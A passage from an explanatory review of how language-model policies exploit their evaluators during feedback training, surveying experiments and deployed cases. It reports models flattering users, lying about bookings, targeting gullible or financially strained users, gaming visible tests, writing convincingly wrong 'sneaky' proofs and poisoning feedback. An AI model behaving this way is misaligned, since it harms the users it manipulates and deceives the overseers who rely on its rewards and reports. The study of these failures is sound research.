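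Such a small minority can matter if the policy can recognize its members. Suppose a harmful reply gains one unit of feedback from a susceptible user and loses one unit with anyone else. A policy that treats everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if more than half of all users are susceptible, but a policy that can detect a cue gains if more than half of the users *showing that cue* are susceptible. When 2% of all users are susceptible, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A cue found in 99% of susceptible users and 1% of others meets this condition, but 90% and 10% would not be enough. The descriptions in the experiment probably made recognition easy, since they portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

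Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

Targeting of susceptible users is also hard to see in average scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting.

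Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The flattery game predicts this kind of switch when an evaluator penalizes one exploit but not another. The raters still disliked hearing about errors, so blocking one way of hiding them increased the incentive to use another. The experiment does not show whether lying would return if developers later filtered out the new tactic.

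More recent work suggests that policies need not learn from scratch to exploit a person's vulnerability, so feedback training would only have to reward what they can already do. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had simulated customers disclose their circumstances. Twelve models used customers' distress or financial strain to push the sale. Among the nine open models, saying that money was tight raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no issue, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed knowledge. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly pursued the goal. The goal came from a prompt, so the study doesn't show that feedback training causes targeting.

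Filtering may also miss much of this behavior. Jiang and colleagues found that language models used as judges without special training distinguished exploitative sales pressure from ordinary persuasion with at most 62% accuracy on average. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by users who can only rate a model's outputs. A small amount of malicious feedback was enough to make the model repeat false information to other users. If the attackers keep rating outputs, each round of retraining adds more of their labels to the training data.

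Even honest users may not notice that a model has steered them. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which people took advice from versions of GPT-4o that had a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the models as helpful. A reward model retrained on those ratings would learn to reward the advice that had misled them.

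## Experiments in which the evaluator is trained to catch the policy

In ordinary retraining, the evaluator learns about an exploit only if raters see it and object. Developers can instead train an evaluator specifically to detect exploits and a policy to evade it. Their objectives are then largely opposed, so the theorems on cycling apply more directly here than to standard RLHF.

### Older systems with two learners

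Around 1990, Daniel Hillis used simulated evolution to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He also evolved the test lists, selecting those that the current networks failed to sort. This *coevolution* worked better than evolving the networks alone, and the best network it produced used only one more comparison than the best one known.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, trace one of the main difficulties of coevolution to *intransitive superiority*, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A population can then beat its latest opponents in every generation and still end up where it began. They distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. Coevolving systems can also lose their training signal. If one population wins every contest, all members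 of the other get the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones.

In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) tested remedies on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. One of them, the "hall of fame", keeps good players from earlier generations as opponents for later ones, much as fictitious play keeps the whole history. In some later comparisons, players evolved with a hall of fame lost to players evolved without one, although they improved more steadily. Some GAN developers have used a method similar to the hall of fame, training the discriminator on a mixture of the generator's newest samples and stored older ones.

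### Scoring with a judge from outside the loop

For a language model, an external measure can be a judge that never supplies reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, this reward judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. If the reward judge's scores pull away from the stronger judge's as training proceeds, the policy is probably exploiting the reward judge.

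*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove such a divergence. This is true if a judge always scores two points too high, but not if it overrates padding, because its error then grows as the policy pads more. If both judges overrate padding, their scores can rise together while quality falls.

The choice of second judge affects the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for clinical consultation on a rubric reward. Their coverage of relevant content rose by five points, while the appropriateness of their answers, which the reward did not measure, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. The loss was smaller when measured by a judge from the same family as the training judge. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, that judge passed answers that a judge from another family failed, up from about a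 quarter before training.

Even a good outside judge can only show that exploitation has fallen overall. To check whether an old exploit has returned, researchers would have to keep earlier outputs and rescore them with each new evaluator, or let new attackers look for the same weakness.

### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran one of the longest experiments of this kind. A *prover* writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a *verifier*, usually a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

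Each round begins by training a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then restarts from its original weights and trains against this verifier with PPO. Only the mixture of solutions carries over between rounds, so it acts as the archive. The labels come from an answer key rather than raters, so the experiment doesn't test rater error. A few labels may still be wrong, because Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 ChatGPT-generated examples to the dataset.

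The verifier is the Stackelberg leader in this game. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, the game has an equilibrium with the verifier leading exactly when the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. This result is not guaranteed for real networks.

The researchers tested the verifiers by training separate attackers against them over five rounds, using three reward rules. The attackers generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing budget, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against any version after the first. A verifier with a thousandth of the budget remained exploitable until the last round.

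This is fairly good evidence against a simple cycle. If a later verifier had lost the ability to catch an early exploit, a new attacker should have found that exploit about as quickly as the first attacker did. The main limitation is the 8,000-step budget, since a longer attack might have succeeded.

A change to the prover's reward made progress much less regular. In this variant, the helpful prover got a fixed penalty for any incorrect solution, and the sneaky prover got the same penalty for any correct one, however convincing it was. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round one to round three and rose again only from round five. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that adversarial training was weakening the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart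 without learning to check the mathematics. They may also have tuned this variant poorly.

Another variant dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as standard RLHF does. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and the next verifier's training data also included solutions from throughout that round. Overoptimization generally began later in later rounds, though one of the smaller verifiers got somewhat worse partway through. Repeated retraining therefore reduced exploitation in this experiment, as measured by an answer key.

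However, the verifiers from this variant did not always become harder for attackers using the other two reward rules to beat. Testing an evaluator only against the kind of pressure used in training can therefore make it look more robust than it is. The relative size of the two models also affected the main game. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover of similar size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, but they can't rule out poor settings as the cause.

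### Attacking the reward model first

Most feedback training has no answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to find suspicious answers instead. They train an attacking policy whose reward, for any answer that the target model scores above the starting policy's average, is

R₁ − λR₂

R₁ is the target model's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 and 0.5 gets −4. The attacker is therefore rewarded for answers that score high on the target and very low on the second model.

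Developers could instead train the policy with a penalty for answers on which reward models disagree, but small disagreements would mostly add noise. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05). Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70, so large disagreement is useful for finding bad answers.

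Human judges, who did not know which method had produced each answer, counted the attacks on three leading public reward models as successful in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Policies that had simply trained too long against the same models succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, which suggests that each model had its own errors.

Automated judges sometimes missed successful attacks. For one reward model, people counted 83% of attacks as successful, but a Llama model with 405 billion parameters counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that answers that fool the reward model may also fool such judges, so a second model isn't necessarily a reliable outside measure.

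To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary answer in each pair as better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs plus the original data. They then attacked the new model and repeated the procedure. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

Bukharin and colleagues then ran RLHF against the repaired reward model. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the policy's peak quality was only slightly higher than under ordinary training, but it declined much less afterward. With real preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps, according to judges that were not used to provide the reward. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more adversarial examples made the final policy worse, which they attribute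 to the examples being too similar.

Exploitation therefore decreased, as measured by outside judges. The second repaired model was unlikely to forget earlier attacks because it trained on those from both rounds, but two rounds are too few to reveal a cycle. The procedure stopped when the attack failed, which may have happened because few exploits remained or because the attacker had lost its training signal, as can happen in coevolving populations.

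The attack depends on disagreement between its reward models, so it misses errors they all share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The models are likely to share errors that come from the raters. If raters enjoy flattery, two models trained on their labels will both score it highly, and the attacker will get no reward for producing it.

### An auditor inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and train a separate detector, called the Auditor. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores without being detected. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. It is trained on genuine answers, which are responses that human raters preferred and that also pass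 a task-specific check, and on exploits, which are Hacker answers with suspiciously high scores.

Once this game ends, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

gated reward = r × Aᵞ

where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, and one it considers 20% likely keeps 4%.

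The experiments covered sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excess length, and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
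| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

These are outside measures, and useful performance did not drop on them. With the Auditor, the policy solved 38.4% of programming problems on hidden tests, compared with 37.1% with ordinary PPO. All three exploits still ended above their starting levels, with test gaming far above.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the Auditor checking answers continuously, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix. This doesn't fit their design, since the Auditor is also frozen during policy training. More likely explanations are the Auditor's access to internal activations, its checked examples of genuine answers, or the way it multiplies the reward.

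Beigi and colleagues took several steps to guard against known failures of coevolution in the game between the Hacker and the Auditor. After a warm-up, they updated the Auditor only when the Hacker was succeeding, so that neither side would lose its training signal. They trained the Hacker against a slowly changing average of past Auditors to prevent oscillation. To keep the Auditor from forgetting, they stored old Hacker answers, which they call a form of fictitious play.

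Test gaming in the final policy fell from 25.0% with 250 stored answers to 18.4% with 1,000, and hardly changed with 2,000. The researchers did not try a run without a store, so its full effect is unknown. The store also discards answers that the Auditor detects easily, so it could lose all examples of an exploit the Auditor learned to catch early on, and the Auditor could later stop detecting that exploit.

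The final policy's rate of test gaming also varied with how often the Auditor was updated during the warm-up. The rate was 18.4% with one Auditor update for every five Hacker updates, 24.1% with one for every three, and 22.2% with one for every ten. This agrees with the theoretical result that an evaluator does best at a moderate learning speed, though the differences could have other causes.

### Exploits that spread between tasks

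Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker on one task and tested it on the others. When it was trained only on code, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. They report that the spread to other tasks accelerated once exploitation of the trained task leveled off.

The toy games did not show this effect, because a policy there used one exploit at the expense of the other. If exploits tend to rise together, a training loop may already have strengthened one by the time it closes another, leaving the next evaluator with a more developed exploit to catch.

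Auditors also worked on exploits they weren't trained to detect, but unevenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as well as one trained on length. It lowered test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. This supports the earlier suggestion that one penalty can partly reduce several exploits.

None of this shows what would happen over many rounds of policy training. The reward model and the Auditor are both fixed in the second stage, so the evaluator does not adapt as the policy trains. Beigi and colleagues list the dependence on a frozen reward model as a limitation. In iterated RLHF, each refit changes the reward model's activations, so developers would probably have to retrain the Auditor every time.

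### Rubrics and judges that change during training

Several systems update the grading criteria while the policy trains. In *EvoLM* (2026), a rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and a frozen judge scores answers against them. Training alternates between the policy, which earns reward for high scores, and the generator, which earns reward when scores based on its criteria rank pairs of answers correctly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) has a similar design, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

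New criteria can correct an incomplete rubric but not the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two faults. With a weak judge, the policy earned credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet. Training with a strong judge reduced the overall decline in the quality of medical answers from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. The trained policy still won on the rubric but lost when similarly strong judges compared whole answers without a rubric, because the rubric omitted important faults.

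One response is to add criteria as exploits appear. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the DR Tulu system continuously writes negative rules for exploits it detects during training. If the old rules stay in force, a detected exploit should not return. *RubricArmor* (2026) runs the adversarial step earlier and repairs faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, so the repaired rubric has to cover exploits the policy has not yet found.

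*Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random subset of the criteria at each step. Like even penalties in the flattery game, this reduces the gain from exploiting any single criterion, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

The co-evolving systems have not yet had a strong test. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* limits training to 500 policy updates and tests the policy on mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. These benchmarks can reveal lost ability, but a policy could flatter users or pad its answers much more and still score the same on most of them.

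Five hundred updates may also be too few. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against fixed judges and scored them with a larger judge that supplied no reward. Policies severely exploited judges that did not reason before scoring. When the training judges did reason, the larger judge's scores rose slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The two papers' steps are not directly comparable, but a run that ended at 500 would have missed this change. The researchers infer that the policies had probably found effective strategies for getting high rewards. The scores alone can't show whether those strategies made the answers better or exploited a weakness that both judges shared.

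### Evaluators with no outside evidence

An evaluator can keep changing without becoming more accurate. Wang and colleagues describe URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and evaluator. When the rewards came only from the model itself, the model often failed to become a reliable evaluator, and the method also needed human preference data.

The earlier model of a single cue helps explain why. In it, the next credit for a cue was 1 + *e*·*c*, where *c* is the current credit and the 1 came from the raters' own judgment. If the labels come only from the model being retrained and repeat its current preferences, the 1 disappears and *e* equals 1. The next credit is then *c*, so retraining leaves any credit unchanged, including one that gives flattery a large bonus.

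*Cooper* (2025) avoids this by using rules that identify correct answers precisely. It updates the reward model together with the policy and reports that this reduces exploitation. The method suits questions with checkable answers, where rater error is already a smaller problem.

Wang and colleagues recommend either outside preference data or adversarial competition to keep the policy and the evaluator from settling on shared mistakes. Their example of competition is APO, which trains the reward model and the policy against each other without new human labels at every step. But competition alone doesn't establish which answers are good. The experiments above took that information from an answer key, from checked examples, or from the assumption that ordinary answers are better than the attacker's. If that information is wrong, the evaluator will learn to misjudge answers.

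They also warn that the two sides may converge on a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", in which exploitation continues but is harder to see. The prover-verifier experiment offers some support. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions contained fewer obvious mistakes. GPT-4 rated the average part of each solution as increasingly sound, though it still found at least one clearly faulty part. People given 45 seconds per solution also became worse at recognizing that these solutions were wrong. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the human results come from a pilot study with design flaws.

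Unlike an ordinary policy, the sneaky prover was rewarded specifically for being wrong and convincing. In the variant without roles, people's accuracy did not change significantly across rounds, though those results also came from a flawed pilot. The helpful prover's solutions became more often correct and easier for people to judge, but they were less accurate than those of a prover trained for correctness alone. Adversarial training can therefore make a policy's honest work easier to check while making a deliberate attacker's remaining errors harder to find. Even if a verifier accepts fewer wrong solutions, the ones it does accept may be harder for human raters to judge.

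## What deployed systems show

Most of the experiments so far used simulated raters, and most stopped within five rounds. Companies run their loops with real people and for longer, and some have published accounts of them, which outsiders can rarely check. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open-model developer has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Developers also tend to change several things between versions, so their records can show that a behavior rose or fell but seldom why.

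### Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that Anthropic ran roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked with the current models and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. They used several policy snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied.

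Bai and colleagues retrained because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers. In one test, they split the labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores stayed similar for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to a shortage of labels on high-scoring answers. The newest policy could produce more of these answers for people to label.

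Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this loop to policies trained on a fixed dataset. The loop's policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number, drawn evenly from early models, models that returned the best of several samples, and the loop. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the gain didn't come only from more labels. The two runs also differed in their training prompts, which each took largely from its own comparisons. Wolf and colleagues later found the same preference with a simulated rater.

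The policies improved, but the loop did not eliminate reward model error, and the reward models' predictions didn't match the crowdworkers' verdicts. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the early models and 67% of those from the loop. Bai and colleagues took the drop as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so the comparison could not reveal rater error.

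In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave a similar reason for retraining. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's answers change, so Meta collected labels on the latest policy's answers before training the next policy. It collected these labels weekly, eventually gathering more than a million comparisons. Meta trained five successive versions, at first by sampling several answers to each prompt and training the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one.

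The third version was trained only on the second version's answers, and it became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without figures, that this solved the problem. The policy lost the skill because its own training data covered only the latest round. Pooling the reward model's labels across rounds doesn't prevent that.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

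*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a much longer record, covering 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight versions followed the public launch in July 2024. Meta wanted to increase both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much the active users did). The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week, and seven of the eight raised both measures.

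The researchers also tested four successive reward models on four batches of labels from live conversations. Each model trained on all the labels collected up to its date.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
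| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did little better than chance on the next month's labels. Retraining brought accuracy back above 60%, so the reward model did go out of date between rounds. Changes in the policy are one likely cause, but Meta also added image generation during this period, and Nie and colleagues point to shifts in live conversation. On labels for fixed conversations, accuracy on later batches was somewhat higher, at 56% to 62%.

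The September column is close to the test for forgetting that the simulations lacked. Later reward models predicted the September labels slightly better than the first one had. With pooled labels and nearly constant annotator instructions, this evaluator didn't forget what it had learned from earlier labels, at least over about three months. If an old exploit had come back, the reward model would probably still have penalized it, provided the early labels had.

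Version 12 was the exception among the eight public releases. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal traffic, did so in only 43.7%. Among users, engagement breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. This is overoptimization in a live product, with user behavior in place of the gold reward model. Meta now aims for the reward model to score a new version higher in less than 65% of comparisons, which limits how far the policy moves in each round. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and engagement rose again, although other parts of the training changed too.

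Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 also raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so the problem could not be seen from engagement alone at first. Meta then changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emojis became less common. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but the correction depended on people who counted emojis and decided that there were too many. The share of answers with emojis still rose by 238.5% from the first version to the last, though some of that increase may suit playful characters.

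A separate experiment shows why correcting the reward model may not be enough. The researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues suggests another possible cause, that answers with emojis scored higher for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

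Another test gives unusually clear evidence that fresh data helps. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the second. This comparison isolates the effect of the prompts, whereas the version-by-version record mixes new data with new algorithms and product features. The test still measures only engagement, which would also rise if people came back for flattery.

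### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of feedback training in a deployed system began with a change to the reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

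Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor a run without the new signal.

A modest change of weights could have a large effect even if the raters' taste for flattery stays the same. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, flattery loses 0.1 points overall. At 36%, it gains 0.08. With the KL penalty of β = 0.04 used in earlier examples, the optimal policy's odds of flattery would fall to about a twelfth of their starting value in the first case and rise about sevenfold in the second.

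OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) late that night and started returning users to the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

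Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers, so a model trained to earn approval should have done well on it whether or not its answers had improved. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That plan resembles the delayed judgments in *RLHS*.

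Nie and colleagues at Meta found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to score flattery highly. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to react once they got a concrete answer, so the models learned to score wordy answers above useful questions. They therefore used these models only to help rank candidate answers for imitation, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

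OpenAI intervened from outside the feedback loop by withdrawing the model, without waiting to see whether further ratings would turn against flattery. The episode shows how quickly rater-directed behavior can grow, but not whether it would have settled or receded under continued training. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

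### Leaderboards as a slower loop

Public leaderboards create a feedback loop that no single company runs. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. Developers can adapt their next models to the voters' preferences, and the operator can change how it calculates the scores.

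LMSYS, the research group then running the leaderboard, made such a change in *Does style matter?* (2024). It wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low compared with what users reported. When it controlled for answer length and markdown (formatting such as headings, lists and bold type), the ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style strongly affects a model's position.

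A control of this kind adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · (difference in style)

The votes determine both γ and the models' strengths. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival whose answers have the same formatting but are shorter, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the extra length accounts for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. The control subtracts an estimate of a voter preference from the score without changing the preference itself, and it does so only for features that the operator has thought to measure.

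Chen, Chiang and colleagues soon added controls for emojis and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after observing that recent models on the leaderboard seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. This observation doesn't show that the earlier control caused warmth to replace length as an exploit, because developers had other reasons to make their models warmer, including their own users' ratings.

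The estimates also come from ordinary votes rather than experiments. Arena cautions that positive sentiment may go together with better answers, in which case controlling for it would remove some credit a model deserves. Controlling for length has the same problem when the extra words carry content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

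### The dispute over selective testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had been adapting to the voters with the operator's help. They examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such models on the leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

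To measure the advantage of multiple entries, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The scores of the identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, luck alone would put the better of two identical entries about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A larger gain requires variants that differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

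Private testing also gives developers more of the leaderboard's prompts to train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited. The model may have learned what voters like or become better at the kinds of prompts they write.

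LMArena disputed the charge of favoritism. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that all providers may test multiple variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. It promised to state the testing rule explicitly and mark retired models clearly. It also defended testing multiple variants, and The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes its view that it is good to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

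As fresh votes come in, a model that scored well by chance will lose its advantage, but a model that a developer picked because its style pleases voters will keep winning, because the new voters share the taste of the old ones. Whether optimizing for voters is good therefore depends on how well they judge.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customized for human preference, according to a statement from the leaderboard's operator reproduced in Willison (2025). The operator said Meta should have made this clearer. It then released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the public version to the leaderboard. Its policy, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before launch is identical to the one they intend to release. This prevents a company from showing voters one model and customers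 another, but the company can still train the released model to please voters.

### Sycophancy from one generation to the next

Neither OpenAI's two accounts nor Meta's record gives sycophancy rates that can be compared across model generations. OpenAI describes the change in GPT-4o only in words. Nie and colleagues tracked twelve measures across their 15 versions, but sycophancy was not among them.

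Two of those measures come close to measuring sycophancy. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, and they may well be for characters meant to entertain. But growing sycophancy could produce the same changes, since a model that agrees more also lectures less. So these results can't show whether sycophancy declined, leveled off or was replaced by something else.

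A steady fall in a developer's sycophancy scores could mean that its models flatter less, or that they flatter in ways the test doesn't cover. The second is possible because a company that uses a test to decide which models to release selects for models that pass it, much as private testing on a leaderboard selects for models that please its voters. To tell the two apart, developers would have to rerun the same conversations on every generation of models, add new ones that played no part in training or release decisions, and track behaviors that nobody was trying to reduce. Overconfidence would be a good one to track, since it rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.
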